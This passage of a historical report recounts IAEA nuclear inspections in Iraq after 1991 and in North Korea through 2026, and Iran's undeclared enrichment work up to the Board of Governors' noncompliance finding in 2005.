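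Satellite images next led inspectors to an army barracks where Iraq was hiding equipment from Tarmiya. In June, guards refused to let them in. While they waited at the front gate, a convoy carrying the equipment tried to leave by the back. Inspectors photographed it, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of agency reports by the Federation of American Scientists. After senior UN and IAEA officials visited Baghdad, Iraq admitted on 7 July that it had several enrichment projects, but said they were peaceful.

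On 18 July the Board of Governors found Iraq in noncompliance and reported the case to the Security Council. Findlay notes that it was the agency's first noncompliance case. The Council had already imposed sanctions and ordered inspections because of the war, and those inspections had produced the evidence for the finding.

Inspectors also confirmed that Iraq had secretly separated about 5 grams of plutonium from material irradiated in one of its declared reactors. This was far too little for a bomb, but it meant Iraq had used a reactor under safeguards for undeclared work. On 15 August the Council passed Resolution 707, which condemned Iraq's violations and demanded a "full, final and complete" declaration. The resolution also banned all nuclear activity in Iraq except the use of radioactive isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

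On 23 September, acting on information from foreign governments, inspectors arrived unannounced at an office building in central Baghdad to look for the programme's documents. They found metal trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials took the documents by force, kept them for about six hours and removed some before returning the rest, but several inspectors had hidden papers in their clothes. One of these papers was a progress report showing that Iraq had built a site called Al Atheer to develop and produce nuclear weapons.

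The next day the team searched the programme's headquarters and found records of its foreign purchases. Iraqi forces surrounded the inspectors in the car park and demanded the documents and photographs back. The inspectors refused and stayed for four days, sleeping in and around their vehicles and speaking to journalists by satellite phone. The Security Council supported them, and Iraq let them leave with the material after they agreed to make a list of it with Iraqi officials.

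The documents from the first building included about 1,300 of the 1,574 technical reports the programme had produced. Iraqi officials still insisted that staff at Al Atheer were only studying what would be required if leaders ever decided to build a bomb.

The Wisconsin Project's *The Iraqi Bomb* reports that many inspectors blamed the IAEA's timidity for wasting early leads, and that the agency feuded with UNSCOM, which received intelligence from the United States and other governments. The September raids suggest that the agency had become less timid by then, but Iraq kept its main centrifuge site hidden for another four years.

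### Destroying the plants and removing the fuel

Coalition aircraft had damaged many of the nuclear sites during the war. They had largely destroyed the enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, but had not bombed the centrifuge sites at Rashdiya and Al Furat because the coalition did not know about them. Equipment that Iraq had moved also survived, as did most of its scientists and records. Inspectors still had to find out how much of the programme remained.

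The inspectors had Iraqi workers pour concrete into the sealed boxes used for handling dangerous materials. They began destroying the large magnets in late 1991, and demolished the main buildings at Al Atheer between April and June 1992. In all, the agency used explosives to destroy more than 50,000 square metres of floor space. It also destroyed or disabled over 1,900 items of equipment and 600 tonnes of special metals.

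Most of this work was complete by November 1992. The agency removed the fresh and lightly used reactor fuel in three shipments between November 1991 and June 1992. The heavily used fuel was highly radioactive and harder to move, and the last of it left for Russia in February 1994. Iraq then had no known bomb-usable material. The Council had expected the agency to finish in months, but it took almost three years.

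In August 1994 the agency established a permanent presence in Baghdad. Until then, Baute writes, it had occasionally sent teams from Vienna for a limited time. Having staff already in the country made surprise visits much easier. Inspectors sampled rivers, air and soil for traces of nuclear work and checked machines that Iraq could use for either civilian or weapons production.

### What Hussein Kamel's defection exposed

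In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi leaders expected him to talk and invited inspectors to Baghdad at once. They claimed Kamel had concealed information without the government's knowledge, then led inspectors to a cache of documents on his chicken farm.

Iraq now admitted to the crash programme and to the centrifuge work at Rashdiya, which it had previously said took place at Tuwaitha. The new material also showed that Iraq had got further with the explosive part of the bomb than it had said. Kamel added little about nuclear matters when inspectors met him in Amman, because Iraq had deliberately disclosed most of what he could tell them before he did.

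The agency doubted the claim that Kamel had acted alone but did not challenge it, because it wanted Iraqi officials to keep talking. It rejected their 74-page "complete" declaration and spent two years obtaining a new one of more than 2,000 pages, including appendices.

Baute argues that inspectors had broadly uncovered the programme well before 1995. They had found its main enrichment method, its weapons centre and most of its technical reports. But after four years of unlimited legal access, they had still not established where Iraq developed its centrifuges or discovered its plan for the reactor fuel. The right to search any building helps only if inspectors know where to look, and they got the missing information through a defection.

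The IAEA gave its overall account in the *Fourth Consolidated Report of the Director General*, which it sent to the Security Council on 8 October 1997. The agency had found no indication that Iraq had produced a nuclear weapon or could still make a significant amount of bomb material. The report also described more than 40 joint inspections with UNSCOM at sites with relevant equipment, where inspectors had found no signs of prohibited work.

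The IAEA acknowledged in 1998 that finding no indication of banned items did not show that none existed. It said that Iraq had probably kept documents and samples of important parts, and that the programme's scientists were still in the country. Some outside critics wanted answers to the remaining questions about weapons design and missing components, and warned that if Iraq could obtain the uranium or plutonium abroad, it might build a bomb before inspectors noticed.

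### Why Iraq gave way, and why inspections stopped

Military defeat allowed the Security Council to impose terms that Iraq would not otherwise have accepted. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, contrasts Iraq with South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear weapons itself and announced this publicly in 1993. Inspectors in South Africa were checking a decision the government had already made, while in Iraq they had to overcome a government that was trying to preserve what it could of its weapons programme.

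Sanctions gave Saddam a reason to give up more than he wanted to. According to the Iraq Survey Group, ending them was his main aim, and his nuclear ambitions came second. They also made it harder for Iraq to buy equipment and maintain its industry. But they contributed to severe hardship among ordinary Iraqis, which weakened international support for keeping them.

The inspectors also needed a united Security Council. When Iraq obstructed them in 1991, the five permanent members still broadly agreed. Later, France, Russia and China grew more sympathetic to Iraq's claim that it had disarmed, while the United States and Britain insisted that it had not. The Council quarrelled over how to enforce both inspections and sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association.

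Iraq restricted its cooperation with inspectors during 1998. On 15 December UNSCOM's head reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The UN withdrew its inspectors the next day, just before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. Iraq did not let the inspectors resume the work the Security Council had ordered.

The nuclear inspectors left mainly because of a dispute over non-nuclear weapons. By December 1998 the IAEA had no unresolved disarmament issues in its own area, only questions about Iraq's past nuclear work. But its access depended on the same Security Council and the same bargain as UNSCOM's, so its inspections ended too.

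The agency still made occasional visits under Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement to verify the natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium that remained under seal. It warned that these visits were no substitute for the Council's inspections. Staff in Vienna studied satellite images but could not see what was happening inside buildings. Baute describes this as a period in which speculation replaced evidence.

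### The return in November 2002

The United States threatened to use force, and on 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441. It gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and confirmed that inspectors could enter any site, including presidential compounds, and interview Iraqis in private or abroad. IAEA inspections resumed on 27 November, alongside those of UNMOVIC, the body that had replaced UNSCOM.

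By 17 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 237 inspections at about 148 locations, 27 of them new to it, according to its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). Its teams averaged only 14 people but examined more than 1,600 buildings, nearly always without notice. At that pace they would have completed almost 800 inspections in a year, about a quarter of the number the agency now carries out worldwide. A vehicle with radiation detectors also covered about 8,000 km.

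Iraq gave the agency immediate access to every place it asked to see, but scientists at first refused to be interviewed without an Iraqi official present. They later agreed to meet inspectors alone if they could record the conversation. Of the 17 people the agency interviewed under its new powers, only two eventually spoke in private and without a recording.

### Aluminium tubes and forged papers

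US officials pointed to Iraq's attempts to buy large numbers of strong aluminium tubes as evidence that it was rebuilding its centrifuge programme. Foreign authorities had seized a shipment of the tubes in June 2001. Iraq said the tubes, 81 mm in diameter, were for artillery rockets copied from an Italian model.

The agency brought in centrifuge specialists and studied Iraq's designs, purchase records and committee minutes. It found that Iraq had been trying to copy the rocket since before 1987 and had changed the specifications several times to improve it. The specialists concluded that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use the tubes in working centrifuges. They also examined magnets that Iraq had bought and found that Iraq used them in items such as missile guidance systems, electricity meters and field telephones.

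Suspicion had centred on how precisely Iraq wanted the tubes made. The Iraq Survey Group later traced this precision to a committee set up in 2000, which wanted to make the rockets more accurate and allowed the weight of each rocket body to vary by only 30 grams. The group found the engineers' accounts plausible but not always consistent. Iraq later made its own tubes to a looser standard, which suggests the original requirements may have been unnecessary even for rockets. However, the group found no link to a centrifuge programme. Mahdi al-Ubaydi, who had run the programme before 1991, said he would have hesitated "a million times" before trying to change the size of its centrifuges.

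The other main allegation was that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger between 1999 and 2001. Several governments had given the agency documents that appeared to describe the deal. Inspectors compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government and concluded that they were forgeries, and outside experts agreed. The agency rejected the allegations based on them, but noted that forged papers did not prove that Iraq had never looked for uranium. The Iraq Survey Group found only one offer of uranium to Iraq after 1991, from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, which Iraqi diplomats appear to have turned down.

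### A correct finding and an invasion

Director General ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that three months of inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. In the same statement, which the IAEA published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he said that Iraq had become more forthcoming in the previous three weeks, possibly because of growing international pressure.

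ElBaradei did not say the investigation was complete. The agency later estimated that it needed two to three more months to give the Council credible assurance, if Iraq kept cooperating. Some uncertainty would have remained even then, so the agency planned to keep monitoring Iraq with cameras, environmental samples and surprise visits.

The US government did not accept the finding. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television on 16 March that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. The next day the agency withdrew its staff after a warning of military action, and the invasion began on 20 March. The Council had not passed a new resolution authorising the invasion. The United States and Britain argued that earlier resolutions gave enough authority, while France, Russia and others wanted to give the inspectors more time.

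Baute thinks the agency did too little to publicise its work in the 1990s. By 2002 many officials who had followed the inspections had moved to other jobs, and alarming claims on television reached more people than technical reports to the Council. Better publicity might have made it harder to argue for war, but the inspectors had no power to stop governments that had decided not to rely on them.

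The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country without an Iraqi government to obstruct it. It concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq had made no concerted effort to restart it. The group found two scientists who had kept documents and equipment from the old enrichment programmes, much as the IAEA had predicted in 1998. This material could have saved time in a future programme, but it was not evidence of an active one.

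The group also reported that senior officials had assumed Saddam would restart the programme if sanctions ended. This is the strongest support for the argument that inspections offered only a temporary solution, because the Council might not have kept up the pressure for years. But rebuilding would have required new plants and thousands of centrifuges, and fewer than a third of the old centrifuge group's staff still worked for its successor company. Iraq would have struggled to hide work on that scale while inspectors were in the country.

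The invasion ended this monitoring. Looters stripped many of the factories where the agency had been tracking precision machines. In August 2003, the Iraq Survey Group found that looters had taken all the equipment, computers and documents from one of these factories, Al-Nida.

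## North Korea: a correct finding, a refusal and a withdrawal

In North Korea, the IAEA found signs of a false declaration within about two months of starting inspections in 1992. North Korea refused to open the sites that might have shown whether the declaration was false, and in 2003 it became the only country to announce that it had left the NPT. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and outside experts now think the country has dozens of them.

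### The declaration of 1992

North Korea (the DPRK) joined the NPT in December 1985. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997) recounts that the Soviet Union had reportedly made this a condition for supplying power reactors, which it never delivered. North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force on 10 April 1992, nearly five years after the treaty's deadline.

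By then North Korea had been running its own reactor for six years without inspectors. The reactor, at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of Pyongyang, produces about 5 megawatts of electricity. It runs on natural uranium, so it needs no enrichment plant. Britain made the plutonium for its first warheads in similar reactors. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, calls the design ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium and estimates that the reactor could make enough for one bomb a year.

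In its first report to the agency, on 4 May 1992, North Korea listed much more than it had previously put under safeguards. The list included two larger reactors of the same type that were under construction, one of which could have produced 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year, and a "Radiochemical Laboratory" at Yongbyon. Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, visited the laboratory that month and found the building about 80% complete, with 40% of its equipment installed. He said he had no doubt that it would count as a reprocessing plant when finished.

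North Korea said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, when it extracted about 90 grams from a few damaged fuel rods. It also admitted separating a few grams in an experiment in the 1970s. The 90 grams was about 1% of the 8 kg that the agency treats as enough for a bomb.

### Dating plutonium by its decay

Inspectors wiped the insides of the laboratory's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle freshly purified plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so newly separated plutonium starts with almost none. After t years, the ratio between the two is:

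americium-241 / plutonium-241 = e^(0.0485t) − 1

The 0.0485 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 14.3. Americium-241 also decays, but so slowly that the formula can omit its decay over a few years.

| Time since separation | Americium-241 per atom of plutonium-241 |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05 |
| 2 years | 0.10 |
| 3 years | 0.16 |

The method works on tiny traces because the ratio does not depend on how much plutonium the cloth picked up. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in the spring of 1990, samples from mid-1992 should have shown a ratio of about 0.11. A single sample could mislead, because dust from different years can mix and give an age in between. But according to Albright, the agency's results pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

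A second test compared the plutonium North Korea had handed over with the traces of plutonium left in its waste. The longer uranium fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in the plutonium it contains. If both samples came from the same rods, they should have had the same mix of isotopes, but they did not. Blix compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the Security Council that the IAEA (1993) published. He concluded that there should be undeclared plutonium to match the waste, and undeclared waste to match the plutonium.

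North Korea replied that waste from its experiment in the 1970s had mixed with the newer waste. It also said the agency had misjudged how irradiation varied among the fuel rods. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the differences, but not for the glove-box measurements.

The samples could show that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing from it. Inspectors considered whether North Korea had reprocessed extra fuel from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, or had secretly unloaded fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor and extracted several kilograms. Albright used intelligence and the agency's findings to estimate that North Korea might have had 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. He warned that such estimates could be too high,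 because no analyst wanted to be the one who underestimated the danger.

In North Korea, inspectors tested whether the country's declaration was complete, which they had not done in Iraq before the Gulf War. This new approach worked the first time.

### The two waste sites

The next step was to find the missing waste. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Six kilograms would leave enough to fill about half an Olympic swimming pool, and North Korea would have to store it somewhere suitable.

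American satellite photographs showed two likely places at Yongbyon. One was a 50-metre-long building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed two storeys and two trenches that could have carried pipes from the laboratory. In later pictures, soil covered the lower storey. Agency officials had visited the building in September 1992, before they knew about the lower storey. North Korean officials told them the building had only one storey, and the visitors saw only military equipment.

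The second site had the round and square openings typical of waste stores next to Soviet-built research reactors, including the one at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Workers had since covered it with earth, removed the road to it and planted trees.

Blix first tried to arrange an informal visit, which he thought would be easier for North Korea to accept. North Korea had earlier invited agency officials to see any site, declared or not, but it withdrew the offer. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both places, the first the agency had sought at an undeclared site.

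North Korea refused, saying that both sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. It also objected that the agency was relying on intelligence from a third party. This objection had some force, since the pictures came from the United States, which had fought North Korea in the 1950s and never signed a peace treaty with it. But the agency's own samples had raised the doubts before it saw the pictures. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explained that a site's military character could not exempt it from inspection if the agency had reason to think it relevant. Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets.

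The Board of Governors met in closed session in late February to examine the measurements and photographs. On 25 February it decided without a vote that access was "essential and urgent", and asked Blix to report within a month. North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors. The United States and South Korea were holding a large military exercise, and North Korea had declared a "state of semi-war". On 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.

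On 1 April the Board found North Korea in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against, according to The Independent. The Board based its finding on North Korea's refusal to cooperate or admit inspectors, and on the agency's inability to rule out diversion. It did not need proof that North Korea had made bomb material. The refusal kept the most important facts hidden, but it was also a breach that nobody could plausibly deny.

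### A mild resolution and a half-suspended withdrawal

The Security Council adopted Resolution 825 on 11 May 1993 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The Council called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement, asked Blix to keep negotiating and urged other governments to help. It set no deadline and threatened no penalty. Stronger wording would have risked a Chinese veto.

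North Korea called the resolution interference in its internal affairs, according to a report from Blix in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). It then negotiated directly with the United States and agreed on 11 June to suspend its withdrawal from the NPT, which would have taken effect the next day.

North Korea now claimed a "unique" status, neither fully in the treaty nor out of it. It said it had to accept only enough inspection to preserve the "continuity of safeguards", and that full inspections would depend on its talks with Washington. The agency answered that North Korea was still a party to the treaty and had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement.

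In practice, North Korea decided what inspectors could do. Before their visit in August 1993, it said it would admit them only to change the tapes and batteries in their cameras, but it eventually let them do part of the planned work. Cameras then stopped recording for certain periods, and inspectors later found broken seals. In December, Blix told the Board that safeguards no longer gave any meaningful assurance even about the plants North Korea had declared. Because of the gaps in the camera record, inspectors had to use samples and radiation measurements to reconstruct what had happened at the reprocessing plant. They took these in the spring of 1994, and the early results showed no sign that the plant had recently processed fuel.

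### The refuelling that destroyed evidence

The fuel inside the 5-megawatt reactor was also evidence of past activity. North Korea said nearly all of it was the original load from 1986. If that was true, the reactor could not have supplied much fuel for secret reprocessing.

To test the claim, inspectors planned to set aside a few hundred rods from chosen positions when North Korea unloaded the reactor. Rods near the centre of a reactor usually absorb more neutrons than those at the edge, so inspectors who knew where a rod had been could calculate how heavily irradiated it should be after eight years. A rod that North Korea had put in later to replace one it had secretly removed would show less irradiation than expected.

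On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the agency that it had already begun unloading fuel. North Korea had earlier said the work would take two months, and some officials expected it to take much longer. But operators were using a faster machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and one agency official said they were working around the clock. By 27 May they had removed almost half the fuel.

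North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods later, in the storage pond. Inspectors could not have interpreted the results without knowing where each rod had been in the reactor. The Council urged North Korea on 30 May to preserve the evidence, and the agency proposed three ways to do it, but North Korea accepted none. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), the resulting loss was irreversible. Measuring the fuel again could not recover the rods' original positions.

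Albright estimated that the unloaded rods also contained 25 kg of plutonium, plus or minus 8 kg. That was enough for four or five bombs if North Korea separated it.

As a penalty, the Board suspended most technical aid to North Korea, worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea left the agency three days later. The United States proposed gradual sanctions in the Security Council, but it was still trying to win over China and Japan. North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war. Jimmy Carter, the former US president, then flew to Pyongyang and met Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader. Kim agreed to freeze the nuclear programme during negotiations and let inspectors stay at Yongbyon. Kim died on 8 July, but the talks continued under his successor.

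### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to remain in the NPT, freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant, and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States agreed to organise a consortium to build North Korea two modern light-water reactors by a target date of 2003. The reactors would cost about $4 billion, of which South Korea would reportedly pay more than half. Until they were ready, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil. Both governments also promised to ease trade restrictions and move towards diplomatic relations.

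The replacement reactors would have made bomb-building harder, though not impossible. Light-water reactors need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to buy abroad, so suppliers could have stopped selling it. Operators also have to shut down most such reactors to remove fuel, and inspectors can easily notice a shutdown.

The freeze covered the working reactor, the two unfinished ones, the fuel factory and the reprocessing plant. The agency kept inspectors at Yongbyon throughout, with seals and cameras to confirm that the plants stayed idle. Alvarez (2020), who worked for the US government, recalls helping to store about 8,000 spent fuel rods safely and put them under IAEA surveillance.

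Inspectors still could not answer the question from 1992. North Korea did not have to open the suspected waste sites until the consortium had completed a significant part of the reactor project and was about to deliver the key nuclear components. Fischer reports that observers expected reaching that stage to take at least five to seven years. The freeze gave inspectors no practical way to search for plants elsewhere in the country. They could have asked for another special inspection, but North Korea had successfully refused the first.

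### Eight years bought, or defiance rewarded

American critics argued that North Korea had broken a promise and then received reactors, oil and diplomatic attention for agreeing to stop. They feared other governments would follow its example. The agency was unhappy too, because its first attempt to inspect an undeclared site had ended in a years-long delay. Fischer writes that the United States had in effect chosen to live with uncertainty about past plutonium in order to prevent more. Supporters replied that the deal did not require trust, since inspectors would check the freeze and the benefits would stop if North Korea broke it. According to Fischer, the critics could not offer a credible alternative.

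The freeze prevented a good deal of plutonium production. The small reactor could have made enough for about one bomb a year, or eight by the end of 2002, and the stored rods held enough for four or five more, for a total of about a dozen bombs without counting the larger reactors. North Korea had planned to finish the 50-megawatt reactor in 1995, and Fischer estimates that it could have supplied material for five to ten warheads a year. North Korea never completed it, even after the freeze ended, probably partly because construction had stopped for eight years.

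The critics were right that the deal did not end North Korea's interest in a bomb. In October 2002 the US government said that a North Korean official had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea did not answer the agency's questions about it. It did not acknowledge enriching uranium until 2009, and in November 2010 it showed American experts a new centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*. The plant makes the 2002 suspicion much more credible, though it does not prove what existed then.

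On balance, the freeze was worth having because it closed the faster route to a bomb for eight years, at a modest cost compared with a war. Its main weakness was that the benefits came in instalments over many years, so either side could abandon it before the hardest questions were settled. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments at the end of 2002, when the reactors were far from complete.

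### The seals of December 2002

On 12 December 2002 North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, proposed talks on replacing the freeze with ordinary safeguards. North Korea answered that the freeze came from its agreement with the United States and was not the agency's business. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes what happened next.

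| Date in December 2002 | North Korean action |
|---|---|
| 21 | Cut most seals and disabled cameras at the 5-megawatt reactor |
| 22 | Cut all seals and disabled all cameras at the pond holding about 8,000 spent rods |
| 23 | Cut seals on nuclear scrap and equipment at the fuel factory |
| 23–24 | Removed seals and disabled cameras at the reprocessing plant |
| 27 | Told the agency to withdraw its inspectors |

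Only two inspectors remained, and the agency arranged for them to leave on 31 December. Through its monitoring, the agency knew almost at once that the freeze was over and which material was at risk, but monitoring could not stop North Korea from getting at the fuel immediately after cutting the seals.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. Because it had suspended its first notice with one day left to run, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The treaty's other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. Even with a new three-month notice period, North Korea would have left the treaty by April, and the Security Council did nothing in those three months to stop it.

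The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again on 12 February. ElBaradei said the country's "chronic non-compliance" had left the agency no other choice, according to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003).

The Council discussed North Korea in April 2003 but adopted nothing. China opposed pressure through the Council and preferred negotiations. Military action would also have been far more dangerous than in Iraq, because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. From August 2003 China hosted talks with North Korea, South Korea, Japan, Russia and the United States. In September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT, but the governments had not agreed on the order of the steps, and the talks soon stalled.

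### Sanctions after the first test

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later, and three years and eight months after the Board's second referral, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII, imposing its first nuclear sanctions on North Korea. The Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the NPT and accept safeguards again. A state may therefore escape its treaty obligations by withdrawing but still face action by the Council, if the permanent members agree.

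The pressure and further talks led North Korea to agree in February 2007 to shut down Yongbyon again in return for fuel oil, and inspectors returned that July. But the negotiators could not agree on how to verify North Korea's past work. As in 1993, North Korea resisted letting inspectors take samples. In April 2009 the Council condemned North Korea for launching a long-range rocket. North Korea expelled the inspectors within days and carried out a second nuclear test the following month.

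The Council tightened sanctions after every test, and after some missile launches too:

| What North Korea did | Resolution | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test, October 2006 | 1718 (2006) | Bans on major weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods; asset freezes |
| Second test, May 2009 | 1874 (2009) | Ban on nearly all arms exports; a panel of experts to monitor sanctions |
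| Third test, February 2013 | 2094 (2013) | Limits on banking and cash transfers |
| Fourth test, January 2016 | 2270 (2016) | Inspection of all cargo going to or from North Korea |
| Fifth test, September 2016 | 2321 (2016) | Cap on coal exports |
| Missile tests, July 2017 | 2371 (2017) | Ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| Sixth nuclear test, September 2017 | 2375 (2017) | Ban on textile exports; cap on imports of refined oil |
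| Missile test, November 2017 | 2397 (2017) | Refined oil cut to 500,000 barrels a year; North Korean workers abroad to return home |

The early sanctions mainly targeted the weapons programmes and the country's elite. The Council did not seriously restrict North Korea's ordinary trade until 2016, ten years after the first test. Sanctions probably slowed the programme and made it more expensive, but by 2017 North Korea already had weapons it was unwilling to trade away.

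North Korea also evaded the sanctions, for example by transferring oil between ships at sea and stealing cryptocurrency. The panel of experts investigated these cases and published reports naming the ships, companies and countries involved. It had no power to stop ships, but its reports gave governments shared evidence and made violations more embarrassing to ignore.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the annual renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia argued that the sanctions were outdated and should have an end date. It also had an interest in less scrutiny, because the panel was investigating reports that Russia was getting North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The panel closed at the end of April. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team, which lacks the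 UN's authority.

The sanctions remained in force after the veto. They have no expiry date, so ending them would require a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The panel's mandate, however, expired each year unless the Council renewed it, so one permanent member could end the monitoring by vetoing the renewal.

### Yongbyon and the other enrichment sites in 2026

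The agency has no inspectors in North Korea, so it follows the country's nuclear programme through satellite images and published material. Work on a large new building at Yongbyon began in mid-December 2024, and its exterior was largely complete by early June 2025, according to CSIS (2026), an American think tank. That month Rafael Grossi told the Board that the building resembled an enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

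North Korea itself provided confirmation on 3 June 2026, when its leader, Kim Jong Un, visited an enrichment plant and state media published photographs without saying where the plant was. The agency matched the interior to the new building at Yongbyon. In a report dated 28 August, it estimated that the plant could hold up to 28 cascades of centrifuges, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026). The agency also reported that an annex at Kangson had started operating.

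North Korea is also enlarging its first enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reported that construction began in mid-September and the exterior was complete by late October. CSIS names Kusong as a possible further enrichment site.

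VERTIC, a verification research group, estimates that the new plant brings the country's total capacity to about 90,900 units of enrichment work a year. This could produce about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium annually, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). At 90% enrichment, that is about 13 significant quantities. The estimate depends on the number and quality of the centrifuges and how continuously they run, none of which satellite images can show. Grossi said in April 2026 that any increase in production was "not easy to calculate" without a visit, according to Euronews (2026).

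North Korea still makes plutonium in the same reactor that inspectors first saw in 1992. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that North Korea's latest reprocessing campaign yielded 4 to 6 kg. Uranium is now probably by far the larger source of bomb material. Centrifuge plants are harder to find than reactors because they give off little heat.

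Grossi put the arsenal at "a few dozen warheads" in April 2026. The Federation of American Scientists estimated about 60 in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026). These estimates depend on guesses about how much uranium and plutonium North Korea has made and how much it puts into each weapon. At the plant in June, Kim said production of bomb material must keep growing.

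## Iran from 2002 to 2018: slow referral, sanctions and a negotiated limit

Unlike North Korea, Iran stayed in the NPT and kept admitting inspectors while it argued with them. The Board of Governors took three and a half years from the first public disclosure to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council then passed six resolutions in four years, while Iran installed thousands of centrifuges. A 2015 deal, which Iran accepted, set strict limits on enrichment but let it keep part of the programme the Council had ordered it to suspend.

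### Eighteen years of undeclared work

In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. According to the Congressional Research Service, former US officials later said their government had already known about at least some of the work. Inspectors visited in February 2003, and Iran acknowledged that it was building a pilot enrichment plant and a much larger commercial one at Natanz.

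Building the plants in secret was not clearly a breach, because the rule that then applied to Iran required it to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran did breach its obligations by not reporting earlier experiments with uranium.

Inspectors uncovered these experiments gradually. When they found just under 2 kg of imported uranium hexafluoride missing, Iran said it had leaked through faulty valves. But samples from a Tehran workshop, the Kalaye Electric Company, contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match any material Iran had declared. In October 2003 Iran admitted using the missing gas to test centrifuges there. It had also denied making uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate in making hexafluoride, until inspectors found traces in its waste. Iran had made the compound from uranium it had written off as lost in processing.

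The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) set out the full list of Iran's safeguards breaches that November. Iran had worked on centrifuges for 18 years and on laser enrichment for 12, and had produced small amounts of enriched uranium with both. It had also separated a little plutonium from uranium irradiated in its research reactor. It had reported none of this and had often misled inspectors.

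The quantities were mostly small, but the work covered the steps that matter most for a bomb. The agency said it had no evidence so far of a link to a weapons programme, but that after so much concealment it would need time before it could conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful. Iran blamed imported centrifuge parts for the highly enriched particles, and later tests on parts from Pakistan largely supported this.

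### Why the Board waited

The Board could have found Iran in noncompliance that month, but it held back to protect the enrichment suspension that Britain, France and Germany had negotiated in October. Many governments also feared a repeat of the confrontation that had ended in the invasion of Iraq eight months earlier. The Board did warn that it would meet immediately to consider all its options "should any further serious Iranian failures come to light", as quoted by BASIC (2018), a British research group.

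Iran and the Europeans soon disagreed about what the suspension covered, and in November 2004 they negotiated a more detailed one. The Europeans wanted "objective guarantees" that Iran would not misuse its programme, and urged it to give up enrichment eventually, as Langenbach explains in a brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Iran thought inspections and a cap on its centrifuges should be enough. In March 2005 it proposed starting with about 3,000 centrifuges, but the Europeans did not accept. In August they offered trade and help with power reactors if Iran gave up making its own fuel. Iran rejected the offer and restarted its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan.

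The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 24 September 2005. The resolution, which appears in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005), relied on the breaches listed in the November 2003 report and acknowledged "good progress" in correcting them. This evidence was 22 months old, and the main change since then was that Iran had broken the suspension.

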